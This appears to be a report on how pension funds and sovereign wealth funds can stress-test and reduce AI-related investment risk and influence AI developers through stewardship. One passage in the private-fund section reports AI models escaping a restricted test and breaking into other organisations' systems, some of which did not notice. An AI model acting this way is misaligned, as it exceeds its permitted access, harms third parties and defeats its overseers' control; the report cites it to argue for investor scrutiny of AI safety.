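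Over ten years, the effect on bonds can reverse. If yields rise by two percentage points, a typical bond portfolio loses about 12%. But as its bonds mature, the proceeds are reinvested at the higher yield, so the portfolio recovers the loss after about six years and is ahead from then on. In the disappointment scenario, bonds gain at first and then earn lower yields. The initial price change matters to a fund that may need cash during a crisis, while the yield matters more to one that will hold bonds for decades.

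The scenarios can also follow one another. A fund that loses 35% in an AI correction, and then 15% of the remainder when displaced workers and struggling companies stop repaying their loans, keeps about 55% of its original value. The Norwegian fund's staff similarly warn that their own four scenarios could overlap, as crises often do, and that the combined loss would be larger than the loss from any one of them.

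### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

Nobody can yet give a well-founded probability for any of the four scenarios, partly because the record is too short. AI has not caused a systemic financial crisis in the four years since ChatGPT appeared, but that rules out very little. Even if the chance of such a crisis were 53% a year, four years without one would still happen about one time in 20.

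Past periods of market concentration are a limited guide to future returns. According to Norges Bank, the US share market was also highly concentrated in a few companies in the late 1960s and around 2000, and about a decade of weak returns followed each time. But these are only two cases, and the bank found only modest differences between returns in the ten years after periods of high and low concentration more generally.

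A probability would also be hard to interpret, because "AI disappoints" could mean that shares fall by 20% or by 60%. A forecaster can define the event more precisely, but a more detailed scenario is less likely to happen exactly as described. Central banks, governments and investors will change the outcome by reacting to events and warnings.

Asset owners have to make some judgment about likelihood when they decide which scenarios to test. The Norwegian fund's staff consider both probability and severity, so they leave out some catastrophes that they think very unlikely. For its geopolitical scenarios, Norges Bank also assigns probabilities to different courses of events and reviews them every quarter, partly using market data, but it doesn't publish the details. Even rough estimates can be useful, because someone who doubles one has to explain what has changed.

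An expected loss calculated from a rough probability is also rough and should not be treated as a measurement. If the yearly chance of a 35% loss is 1%, the expected loss over ten years is about 3% of the fund, but if the chance is 5%, it is 14%. No available evidence establishes which probability is right. A board can learn more by asking whether the fund could still pay pensions after a 35% loss and checking whether its decisions would change across the range of plausible probabilities.

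### What climate scenarios got wrong

Many pension funds have already tried to estimate losses from a danger with no close precedent, namely climate change. Some of their estimates were implausibly small. DICE, a well-known model by the economist William Nordhaus, calculates the economic damage from warming of T degrees Celsius, as a percentage of world output, as roughly

0.236 × T².

This gives a loss of 2.1% of world income at 3 °C and 8.5% at 6 °C. It is hard to believe that the loss at 6 °C would be so small, because six degrees is about the difference between the last ice age and the climate before industrialisation. Economists had evidence about small changes in temperature and extended the curve far beyond it.

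*The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (Trust, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), a report by British actuaries and climate scientists, criticised financial firms for relying on models of this kind. Many of the models left out tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, because their effects were hard to quantify. Leaving a danger out of a model has the same effect as assuming it does no damage. An AI scenario that includes productivity but omits cyber attacks would repeat the mistake.

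Researchers have made errors in the other direction too. In 2024 Kotz, Levermann and Wenz published a much higher estimate of climate damage in *Nature*, and a network of central banks used it in its scenarios for financial firms. Critics later found that removing Uzbekistan, whose data were faulty, cut the projected loss by 2100 from 62% of world output to 23%. Kotz and colleagues retracted the paper in December 2025. If every fund takes its AI scenarios from one supplier, an error like this will affect them all.

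The Norwegian fund's extreme-weather scenario avoids some of these problems because it describes an event instead of an average. Crops fail in two major food-producing regions at once, food prices jump, and investors expect higher inflation and slower growth. An AI scenario can be just as specific. Instead of assuming that AI reduces GDP by 2%, it can assume that payments stop for five days while interest rates are rising, which gives a fund's staff an event to work through.

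### A wider British test

In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee urged regulators to run AI-specific stress tests and abandon what it called a "wait and see" approach (Insurance Journal, *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say*, 2026). In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected that description and wrote that the Bank of England was already analysing a range of AI scenarios so that its broader stress tests would cover them.

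The Bank of England may also go beyond the operational test it plans for 2027. Turmoil caused by AI is one option for its next system-wide exploratory scenario, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), which cites people familiar with the discussions. As of October 2026, the Bank had not chosen a subject.

A system-wide test can find problems that a fund can't find alone. In an ordinary test, each institution calculates its losses from prices the regulator has chosen. In a system-wide test, institutions also report what they would do, and the Bank examines whether their plans are compatible. Suppose 20 pension funds each plan to raise £3 billion by selling corporate bonds. Each plan looks reasonable, but together the funds would have to sell £60 billion, perhaps to insurers that also plan to sell.

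The Bank of England has completed only one such exercise. In December 2025 it announced a second, which covers private markets and uses the scenario with 7% inflation. The final report is due in early 2027, according to a Bank news release. If an AI exercise began after that and took as long, its results would not appear until 2028.

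## What asset owners can change in their portfolios

An asset owner that could not meet its obligations after an AI shock can hold less of the assets that would cause the loss, or make sure it has money available when the loss occurs. Each measure costs money in years without a crisis, and several work only in some kinds of crisis. The owner also has to know how much of its portfolio depends on AI, which a list of holdings by asset class usually doesn't show.

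### One bet in five asset classes

Suppose a $10 billion pension fund holds six kinds of assets, none more than 40% of the total. If spending on data centres then collapses, the holdings in each class that rely on that spending lose value.

| Asset class | Amount | Part that depends on AI spending | Fall in that part | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | $4.0 billion | $1.4 billion | 60% | $840 million |
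| Corporate bonds | $2.0 billion | $0.3 billion | 20% | $60 million |
| Infrastructure | $1.5 billion | $0.9 billion | 40% | $360 million |
| Private credit | $1.0 billion | $0.5 billion | 30% | $150 million |
| Power companies | $0.5 billion | $0.3 billion | 40% | $120 million |
| Government bonds | $1.0 billion | None | | None |

A trustee who counts only the fund's AI shares will find $1.4 billion at risk and a loss of $840 million. Counting all the fund's AI exposure raises the amount at risk to $3.4 billion and the loss to $1.5 billion, before any losses on its other assets.

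These figures are invented, but the overlap exists in real markets. On 27 January 2025, a cheap model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek made investors doubt that AI would need as much computing power as they had expected, and Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. Shares in the power producers Constellation Energy and Vistra, which had risen on hopes of sales to data centres, fell by 21% and 28%.

To find holdings that depend on the same company, a fund's staff can trace each holding's income back to whoever ultimately pays it. For example, a portfolio might include a data-centre vehicle that collects rent from a tenant, a power producer that sells electricity to the same site, and a private credit fund that lends to both. Adding up the holdings by payer instead of by asset class may show that all three depend on one AI developer for income.

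Asset owners can also use share prices to check their exposure to AI. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured weekly growth in AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 models. They then estimated how closely each company's shares moved with that growth. Retail had the most positive exposure, and health and non-durable goods had the most negative, so a fund that looks only at technology companies would miss a good deal of its exposure. This check doesn't work for private loans and infrastructure because appraisers value them only a few times a year, which makes them look steady and unrelated to AI shares until an owner has to sell.

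Moving money between asset classes can therefore reduce AI risk less than it seems to. If the fund sells $500 million of AI shares and buys into a data-centre fund, its reported technology weight falls by five percentage points. But the fund still depends just as much on AI spending, and in the example its loss on that money falls only from $300 million to $200 million.

### Caps and equal weights

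A cap limits the weight of any one company or sector in an index. An equal-weighted index gives every company the same weight. In August 2026, technology made up about 17% of the equal-weighted S&P 500 and 38% of the ordinary one (Estrada, 2026, *Why ‘equal weight’ S&P 500 funds are having a moment*). If technology shares fell by 50% and all others by 10%, the equal-weighted index would lose about 17% and the ordinary one about 25%.

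Equal weighting is an imprecise way to avoid AI because it also changes a portfolio's other exposures. S&P Dow Jones Indices attributes more than half of the equal-weighted index's historical excess return to its greater weight in smaller companies. Each quarter the index also sells shares that have risen and buys shares that have fallen, which tilts it towards cheap shares and away from recent winners. An investor who adopts it to avoid an AI correction is therefore also betting on smaller companies and cheap shares, and against recent winners.

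Very large funds can't use equal weighting. If Norway's sovereign wealth fund spread $750 billion equally across 500 American companies, it would put $1.5 billion into each. That is 15% of a company worth $10 billion, but the fund may own no more than 10% of any company's voting shares.

### Norway's debate about its index

Norway's finance ministry chooses the index that the country's sovereign wealth fund follows, and parliament endorses the most important decisions. The Norwegian government's 2026 white paper attributes about 97% of the fund's value to the money paid in and the return on that index. The managers at Norges Bank may deviate only a little from the index, and over 20 years they have beaten it by an average of 0.12 percentage points a year.

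The index holds thousands of companies, but many of the largest now depend on the same things, including the return on AI infrastructure and access to advanced chips. Tangen said in August that companies used to run into different problems, whereas now a single problem could sink many of them (Digi.no's *Tangen*, 2026). The ministry asked Norges Bank in February to assess this concentration.

On 1 September Norges Bank advised against caps on countries, sectors or companies. It argued that market weights reflect investors' overall judgement of companies' prospects, so a cap could make the fund it manages miss the best performers. Somebody would also have to decide how much concentration is too much. A sector cap would catch only part of the AI exposure, because companies outside the technology sector also owe some of their value to AI. A company cap applies to a legal entity, so if a very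 large company split in two, each half could fall below the cap while the fund's exposure stayed the same.

These objections to the design of caps are strong. The evidence on cost does not fully support Norges Bank's summary that lower caps have consistently reduced returns. The bank modelled the effect of company caps on a global share index from 1994 to June 2026.

| Largest weight for one company | Yearly return | Volatility |
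|---|---|---|
| No cap | 8.80% | 15.36% |
| 3% | 8.82% | 15.36% |
| 1% | 8.71% | 15.34% |
| 0.25% | 8.67% | 15.61% |

The 3% cap did slightly better than no cap. Even the strictest cap lowered returns by only 0.13 percentage points a year, which would have left an investor about 4% poorer after 32 years. But the caps did almost nothing to reduce volatility, so on this record they cost investors little and had no visible benefit.

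The record is also a poor guide to what a cap would do now, because the 1% cap moved only 2.2% of the index's value on average. At the end of 2025, the seven largest US technology companies made up about 17% of the fund's share portfolio, and capping each at 1% would have cut that to 7%. If those seven then beat other shares by 20 percentage points in a year, the portfolio would trail the uncapped index by two points, or about 300 billion kroner.

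The cap's protection would depend on how far the damage spread. In the fund's own AI stress test, its shares lose 53%. If the seven companies fell by 70% in that scenario and the rest by just under 50%, the cap would reduce the loss from 53% to 51%. It would help much more in a crash confined to AI companies.

Norges Bank's comparison found that average returns over the past 50 years were similar after high and low concentration, at 7.4% and 7.6% a year above cash respectively. But the worst decade after high concentration trailed cash by 5.5% a year, enough to leave an investor 43% behind cash after ten years, while the worst decade after low concentration still beat cash by 2.6% a year. This is weak evidence, because 50 years contain only five separate decades, but a fund that must keep paying out should care more about the worst case than the average.

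Tangen can't simply sell the AI companies. "We do not have that kind of risk budget," he said in January, according to IPE (2026). The mandate limits the expected volatility of the gap between the fund's return and the index's to 1.25 percentage points. Suppose the return on the seven giants, relative to other shares, has a volatility of 20%. Cutting them from 17% of the share portfolio to 7% would then create a gap with a volatility of two points in that portfolio, or 1.4 points in the whole fund, which exceeds the limit.

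Following an index also has a political purpose. Politicians and voters can judge the managers against it, and a fixed rule requires the managers to buy shares after a crash, when public opinion may favour selling. Still, the ministry already departs from market weights by holding less in North America to diversify, so departing further would not break a principle.

Norges Bank suggested considering more unlisted assets as another way to diversify. That would help if the fund bought toll roads or water networks, but much less if it bought data centres and the power stations that supply them.

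### What leaving early has cost

Investors who reduced their exposure to the largest companies before 2026 gave up a lot of money. PortfoliosLab's *^SPXEW vs. ^GSPC* lists the yearly price changes of the equal-weighted and standard S&P 500.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary index | 24.2% | 23.3% | 16.4% | 78% |
| Equal-weighted index | 11.6% | 10.9% | 9.3% | 35% |

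Silverblatt's *Market Attributes* puts the ordinary index's return at 88%, including dividends. Yearly figures from YCharts imply a return of about 41% for the equal-weighted index, after tax on dividends. A few companies accounted for most of the gap. Vörös (2025) calculated in *Rallies, Records and Relentless Restlessness* that the 20 largest produced 68% of the ordinary index's return in 2024 and 61% in 2025 up to mid-December.

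This reversed in 2026, when equal weighting did better. Estrada reports that an equal-weighted fund gained 15.95% up to 26 August, compared with 12.37% for an ordinary one. In October the equal-weighted index beat the ordinary index by 5.7 percentage points, its widest monthly lead since 2009, according to a Kobeissi Letter newsletter post in 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Equal-Weight's Biggest Monthly Edge Over Cap-Weight Since 2009* (2026). But an investor who had switched at the start of 2023 needed to beat the ordinary index by about a third to catch up, and equal weighting's combined lead over these two periods was only about 9%.

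A fund doesn't have to move everything. One that switched a fifth of its American shares at the start of 2023 would have ended 2025 with about 5% less in them than if it had done nothing. Giving up that 5% is reasonable only for a fund that couldn't pay its pensions after a crash.

### Bonds, cash and less borrowing

The stress tests showed that government bonds help mainly in crashes where central banks can cut interest rates. Norway's sovereign wealth fund uses its bonds to reduce swings in its value, provide cash and earn extra returns for taking risk. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) recommends cutting the government share of the fund's bond index from 70% to 50%. The fund's managers think a 50% share would still cover its need for cash in turbulent markets.

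The change would affect about 6% of the whole fund. If the replacement bonds did 15 percentage points worse than government bonds in a crisis, the fund would lose an extra 0.9% of its value. That is a small risk for Norway, whose fund has no pension payments due soon, but a fund with large fixed payouts has more reason to keep bonds it can always sell.

Inflation-linked bonds protect against rising prices, but their market value still falls when real interest rates rise. In 2022, US inflation-linked bonds lost about 12%, even though inflation was the highest in 40 years. They suit a fund that can hold them to maturity. At the real yield of 2.95% available in early December 2026, money invested in a ten-year bond would buy about a third more at maturity, whatever happened to prices, provided the government paid. The fund would give up the higher return that shares might have earned.

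Holding cash lets a fund avoid selling assets at the bottom of the market, but the amount needed can be large. Suppose a European pension fund has €10 billion. It pays out €200 million a year more than it receives, and has promised €700 million to private funds that can demand the money at any time. It has also hedged €2 billion of American assets against a fall in the dollar. If the dollar rises by 15%, the fund must immediately pay €300 million on the hedge, while the matching gain on its American assets exists only on paper. It could therefore need €1.2 billion within a year, which is 12% of its assets before the crisis and 18% after a loss of 35%.

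A fund can hold some of this cash in short-term government bonds, which do nearly as well as bank deposits if markets stay open. If cash earns three percentage points a year less than shares, each extra €500 million held in cash costs €15 million a year in forgone returns. Cash also loses value to inflation. In a severe cyber attack, a fund may be unable to move its cash, so it makes sense to use more than one bank and custodian.

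Borrowing less reduces the need for cash. A fund with €100 of its own money and €130 of assets loses 45.5% of its own money when the assets fall by 35%, and its lenders may demand repayment on the same day. If it borrows at 4.5% and earns 7%, giving up the debt costs it 0.75% of its own money a year. Borrowing less is the most dependable of these measures because it works whatever causes the loss. It prevents forced sales, but the fund still loses 35% on the assets it keeps.

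### Options

A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price until a set date. Suppose a fund with $4 billion of shares pays 2% of their value each year for one-year options to sell at 20% below today's price. If the shares fall by 53% that year, the options pay 33% of the original value, or $1.3 billion. If the shares don't fall by more than 20% in any year for ten years, the fund spends about $800 million on options that pay nothing.

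The options pay little in a moderate fall and nothing in a slow one. If shares drop by 15% a year for three years, they lose 39% in total, but no single year's fall reaches 20%, so the fund loses its premiums as well. Options also become expensive once investors are frightened, and an option on a share index doesn't cover losses on private loans.

A fund's size also limits its use of options. To insure all its shares with them, Norway's fund would need sellers who could pay it about $500 billion in the middle of a crash. Options make most sense for a smaller fund that faces a specific danger over the next year or two, such as breaching a solvency rule.

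### AI shares as insurance against AI

AI shares, which the measures so far treat as a danger, could also offset some of a fund's other losses if AI displaces workers and AI companies keep the profits.

In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) turns this into a model of share prices. Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, but AI agents produced everything except the preface. The "singularity" is a sudden jump in AI productivity. In the main example, total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. An extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to the household as before. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, so their shares pay out most when the household most needs money.

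Investors will pay extra for shares like that. If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, AI shares in the model cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares 13.3 times. At 0.5%, the multiples are 15.5 and 11.1. The premium shrinks if a singularity might also cause extinction, since the shares would be worthless if it did. A high price for AI shares could therefore reflect fear of AI as well as optimism about profits.

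It also makes the insurance expensive. If the event has a 1% chance of happening, AI shares yield about 3.8% a year in dividends and other shares yield 7.5%. An investor who holds AI shares as insurance gives up about 3.7 percentage points of dividend yield a year for protection against an event that may never happen.

Borri and colleagues found that the companies whose shares moved most closely with AI use beat those at the other end of the range by about 0.6% a week between January 2024 and April 2026. Investors normally accept a lower return on insurance, so such high returns are not what one would expect from a hedge. But the period was short, and if investors were repeatedly surprised by how fast AI spread, these shares could have risen strongly while still working as a hedge.

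Whether the hedge would pay off depends on who gets the profits. Suppose displacement costs a pension scheme $1 billion in contributions over ten years, and the scheme holds $750 million of AI shares. Chen's model, with the chance of a singularity set at 1%, implies that a singularity would raise the price of AI shares by about 135%, enough to cover the loss. If half of that gain goes elsewhere, the scheme is about $500 million short. If competition passes the benefits to customers and AI shares fall by 20%, it is $1.15 billion short, though its members would pay less for what they buy.

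Some of the profits may go to companies whose shares the public can't buy. This is central to Chen's argument, because founders and early investors hold much of the equity and some of the eventual winners may not exist yet. In September 2026 Norges Bank still counted OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Databricks as future listings. Anthropic has since gone public, but it sold only a small part of its shares.

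Governments may tax AI's owners and give the money to households. In an extreme case of Chen's model, output rises tenfold but the household's consumption halves. A 30% tax on the owners' consumption would raise the household's consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even with more than a quarter of the revenue wasted. For workers in a country that can tax AI companies, such transfers could matter far more than owning a few shares. Norway's fund, as a foreign shareholder, would bear part of an American tax, but Norwegians who lost their jobs to AI would get none of the payments.

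Uncertainty about AI policy also weakens the hedge. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles by type of AI risk and found that only some types were associated with differences in share returns. Shares that did well when AI policy became clearer gave less protection when policy was uncertain, and mass displacement would probably make policy very uncertain.

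The hedge is a good reason to keep some AI shares, especially for a lender or a pension scheme whose members do office work, but a weak reason to hold more of them than the index does, because much of the gain could go to customers, governments or private owners.

### What to ask before investing through a private fund

Some asset owners buy stakes in AI laboratories and data centres through private funds. The fund manager chooses the investments, and the investors, called limited partners, commit money for about ten years. They generally have no vote at the companies the fund owns and learn only what the manager tells them.

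Angelo Calvello, a consultant and pension trustee, argued in Institutional Investor in 2026 that asset owners should examine AI safety as they would a borrower's credit. In July two OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during security tests, and that two of those organisations hadn't noticed. An outside investor has little chance of spotting such an event if a laboratory's own safety staff can miss it while it is happening.

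Calvello's questions are for private equity firms that own companies with frontier AI in their main product, and they suit a stake in a laboratory equally well:

- What controls does the company have, and who outside it can check that they work?
- How would the fund learn that a control had failed, and how quickly?
- Who is accountable if the AI harms a third party, and how much could the fund lose?
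- Who can halt deployment, and has anyone ever done so?
- Does the company follow a published framework for preparing for dangerous capabilities?

The question about halting deployment is particularly useful because the answer depends on what the manager has already done, which good intentions can't easily improve. Calvello also suggests that failing to ask may breach a trustee's legal duty. No court has gone that far, but asking the questions takes little effort.

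An investor in a data-centre fund should also ask who the tenants are, when their leases end, when the debt falls due and what the manager assumes old chips will be worth. It should then compare the tenants with the companies whose shares and bonds it already owns. It also needs to know whether the manager can demand more money during a crash while limiting withdrawals.

An investor has the most influence over a fund's terms before it signs. It can ask for a side letter, a separate agreement with the manager, that requires prompt notice of serious safety incidents and a yearly list of the largest tenants. A popular fund may refuse because it can raise money elsewhere. A manager with a small stake in a laboratory may not have this information, in which case the investor should commit only what it can afford to lose completely.

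## What asset owners can do about the risk itself

A fund that holds more cash or fewer AI shares will lose less in an AI shock, but this does not make the shock less likely. Some asset owners therefore also try to change how companies build and use AI. They do this through stewardship, which means using votes, engagement with companies and policy work to protect long-term value. The financial case for stewardship rests mostly on the idea of the universal owner.

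### The universal-owner argument

*Universal Owners and Climate Change* (Gosling, 2024) traces the idea of universal ownership to a 1996 book by Robert Monks and Nell Minow. The argument has four premises.

1. The investor owns a slice of nearly everything. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for example, owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Lukomnik, who once oversaw investments for New York City's pension funds, attributes 75–94% of the variability in investors' returns to the general level of the market.
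2. One company's conduct can damage the others. If a developer releases a model that helps criminals attack banks, the banks and their customers bear most of the cost.
3. Investors can change that conduct.
4. They gain more on the rest of the portfolio than they lose on the company that changes.

If all four hold, a pension fund should sometimes want a company it owns to earn less, because the fund expects to end up with more money overall. Gosling reduces the argument to two tests: whether reaching the goal would plausibly improve the portfolio's return for the risk taken, and whether investors can plausibly help to reach it.

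### A safety measure that costs shareholders money

Anthropic delayed training a new model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). If a company is worth $1.75 trillion and investors require a 9% annual return, delaying all its profits by a month lowers its value by about 0.7%, or $12.5 billion. One late model would delay only some of those profits, though rivals might win customers in the meantime. Anthropic's shareholders also benefited from the stronger safeguards, because a thief could have sold or given away the weights, which are the company's main asset.

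Suppose a $100 billion pension fund has $2 billion in one developer. A safety measure lowers the developer's value by 5%, even after counting the developer's own benefit from fewer accidents, so the fund loses $100 million. A severe AI accident would take 20% off everything else the fund owns, or $19.6 billion. If the measure cuts the chance of that accident from 3% to 2%, it saves the fund $196 million on average, for an average net gain of $96 million. A founder whose whole fortune is in the developer would lose 5%, with no other holdings for the measure to protect.

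The result depends on how much of the portfolio bears the cost.

| Part of the fund in companies that bear the 5% cost | Cost to the fund | Loss on everything else in an accident | Reduction in the chance of an accident needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.1 billion | $19.6 billion | 0.5 points |
| 10% | $0.5 billion | $18 billion | 2.8 points |
| 30% | $1.5 billion | $14 billion | 10.7 points |

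AI-linked companies made up about 30% of the world share index in late 2025. If a slowdown hurt all of them equally, the fund could not break even, because even removing the entire 3% chance of an accident would not make up for the loss. A universal owner therefore has less reason to restrain AI as AI-linked companies become a larger share of the stock market. Cheap measures, such as better security, are still easily worth their cost. A measure that every developer adopts may also cost each of them less than 5%, because customers can't leave for a less careful rival.

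### Why investors may achieve little

A single fund owns very little of any large company. If Railpen, the £34 billion pension fund for British railway workers, put 2% of its money into a $3 trillion company, it would own about 0.03% of the company.

It also has a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose the $100 billion fund spends $1 million on a campaign for safer AI. It owns less than a thousandth of the world's shares, so other investors get more than 99.9% of the benefit without paying. The campaign could still be worthwhile for the fund, which breaks even if the chance of a 20% loss falls by one in 20,000. But nobody could detect an effect that small, and a fund could use the same calculation to justify almost any campaign.

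Even when a company makes a visible change, it is hard to tell whether investors caused it. In January 2018 the California State Teachers' Retirement System and the investment firm Jana Partners asked Apple for better parental controls. Apple announced new controls five months later, but it had said it was already planning some.

An investor's legal duty can also conflict with a director's. Rissman's *When Fiduciaries Collide* describes a hypothetical case in which both are doing their duty: a trustee concludes that a company's conduct endangers the whole pension fund, while the company's board concludes that changing it would hurt the company's own shares. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Delaware court dismissed a Meta shareholder's claim that directors must look after diversified investors' other holdings. It held that directors' duty is to the long-term value of the company's own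 shares.

Asset managers have a similar problem because their clients' interests can conflict. A manager may run an index fund for teachers, who would gain if an AI developer worked more slowly and safely, and a technology fund whose investors would only lose.

If the same few investors persuaded all the AI developers to slow down, the investors could also face antitrust claims, because less competition usually means higher prices. In 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the firms had used their shareholdings to reduce coal production.

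Gosling applied the two tests to the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5 °C. He found it uncertain that this goal would maximise portfolio returns, and the research showed that investors had very little power to bring it about. He recommends modest aims, such as engaging with companies on realistic goals and working on public policy. AI is easier to influence in one respect, since only a handful of companies build frontier models, while thousands emit carbon. But investors know far less about how much damage AI could do, and which measures would prevent it, than they do about climate change.

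### Meetings with companies

Railpen and the consultancy Chronos Sustainability have published a framework for questioning companies about AI. It covers governance, strategy, risk management and performance reporting, according to IPE. As *Responsible AI* describes the process, an investor first sorts its holdings by whether each company develops AI, uses it or does both, and by how heavily the business depends on it. The investor then concentrates on the companies where a failure would matter most, asking who on the board oversees AI, how AI affects strategic decisions and what the company discloses.

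These are sensible questions for a bank or retailer that uses AI, but they are less suited to a frontier developer. A developer could have a board committee and a published policy and still release a dangerous model.

Other investors are at an earlier stage. Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) reports that the California teachers' fund and Connecticut's pension fund use meetings with companies about AI's effects on their workers mainly to gather information. The California fund spoke to 18 companies on the subject in 2025. Majority Action campaigns for this kind of stewardship, so it has no reason to understate the results.

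Investors can gain influence by acting together. Since 2022, the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI has pressed large technology companies to publish ethical principles, show how they apply them and assess their effects on human rights. Mishra (2025), in *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, puts its members' assets at more than $8.5 trillion in early 2024. If the members held 2% of those assets in one $3 trillion company, they would own nearly 6% of the company. That is enough to get a meeting with the chief executive, but the coalition mostly asks for disclosure, which a company can provide without delaying or changing a model.

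### Votes on AI

Shareholders of US companies can also put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Most are requests for a report, and the board can ignore the vote. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) found that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

Those averages understate investors' support, because founders control 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta. The last column below removes the founders' votes, assuming they opposed every proposal and all other shareholders voted.

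| 2026 proposal | Company | Reported support | Support among other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on AI's energy use and climate goals | Amazon | 18.4% | No founder majority |
| | Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
| | Meta | 6.9% | 18% |
| Report on the risks of outside data used for AI | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| | Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| Put the audit committee in charge of AI oversight | Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |
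| One vote per share | Alphabet | 31.2% | 66% |
| | Meta | 26.5% | 68% |

Investors in the three companies voted almost alike on climate, even though support at Amazon looks more than twice as high. Support for repeated proposals changed little in a year. In 2025, the data proposal got 12.4% at Alphabet and 9.9% at Meta, and the climate proposal got 20.1% at Amazon. Average support fell partly because some other proposals were very unpopular, including one for a workers' council on AI at Amazon that received 0.001%.

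According to Insurance Journal, all three boards opposed the climate proposals, arguing that their companies already disclosed enough. None of the AI proposals that Glass Lewis describes covers loss of control or dangerous capabilities, so the vote results don't show how many investors worry about a catastrophe.

Votes against directors can have more force. In 2021 pension funds helped a small investment firm replace three directors of the oil company Exxon, partly over its handling of climate risk. Exxon still bought a large shale oil producer afterwards for about $60 billion. At Meta such a campaign can't succeed while the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes it. Every director won at least 82% of the vote in 2026, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI*. If Zuckerberg backed them all, an 18% vote against one of them would represent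 nearly half of the other shareholders' votes.

Few large American investors have told companies how AI might affect their votes. In February 2026 Majority Action found that none of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds explicitly mentioned AI in their voting policies. Two smaller public funds, San Francisco's and Vermont's, were the first in the US to include board accountability for AI in theirs. Both may oppose directors if poor oversight of AI has harmed shareholders. Railpen considers voting against the responsible director where it finds "egregious social impact" and inadequate governance.

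These policies take effect after harm has occurred. That may deter carelessness about ordinary accidents, but an investor worried about a catastrophe needs to vote on a company's precautions before anything goes wrong.

### Legal limits in the United States and Europe

US rules make it risky for the biggest managers to press companies hard. An investor with more than 5% of a company must file detailed disclosures, unless it is passive enough to use a shorter form called Schedule 13G. In February 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned that investors could lose the right to use the shorter form if they made their support for directors conditional on a change of policy. Rissman says this is why BlackRock and State Street don't engage forcefully with US companies. Funds with smaller stakes don't face this constraint, but they have fewer votes.

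Shareholder proposals have become rarer too. SEC staff used to advise whether a company could leave a proposal off the ballot, but they largely stopped for the 2026 season. Submissions fell from 951 to about 789, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues count 334 proposals that reached a vote, down from 627 two seasons earlier, in *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals*. Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and the staff agreed on only five. It tried to exclude seven in 2026, and none reached a vote.

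Some American politicians want to go further. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has drafted one for state pension funds. Under it, a risk would not count as material if it came mainly from events that are "systemic, general, or not investment-specific in nature". That describes most of the risks a universal owner worries about. In February 2026 the chair of a House committee told California's largest pension fund that its climate investing and labour standards were examples of prohibited activities.

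British and European investors have more freedom than American ones. The UK Pensions Regulator considers managing systemic risk central to a trustee's job, according to Rissman. Majority Action adds that the EU's AI Act has made some AI governance questions matters of legal compliance, which investors can raise without appearing political. Legal & General and Norges Bank Investment Management have published detailed expectations of companies, including independent assessments of AI systems. But most of the leading developers are American, and American managers hold much of their stock.

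### Who controls the developers

Any pension fund can now buy Anthropic's shares on the stock market, but they give shareholders little power. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the company's five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | At most 49.9% of ordinary votes |
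| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of ordinary votes, from a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |

Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". They would have a say if a majority of the founders couldn't agree on how to vote the Class F share, because it would then follow the split among Class A votes. A pension fund can't influence Anthropic's votes by owning shares in Amazon or Google either, since those companies' Class N shares in Anthropic normally carry no votes.

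The Trust is supposed to provide independent oversight. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and four of its five seats were filled in October 2026, one of them by former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. But Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and thinks it looks better suited to good governance than to AI safety.

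Anthropic's legal form is more useful to a universal owner than Meta's. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its directors can therefore accept lower profits for safety more easily than Meta's can. Under Delaware law, investors who together hold at least $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's shares can sue to enforce this balancing duty, though directors have wide discretion in meeting it.

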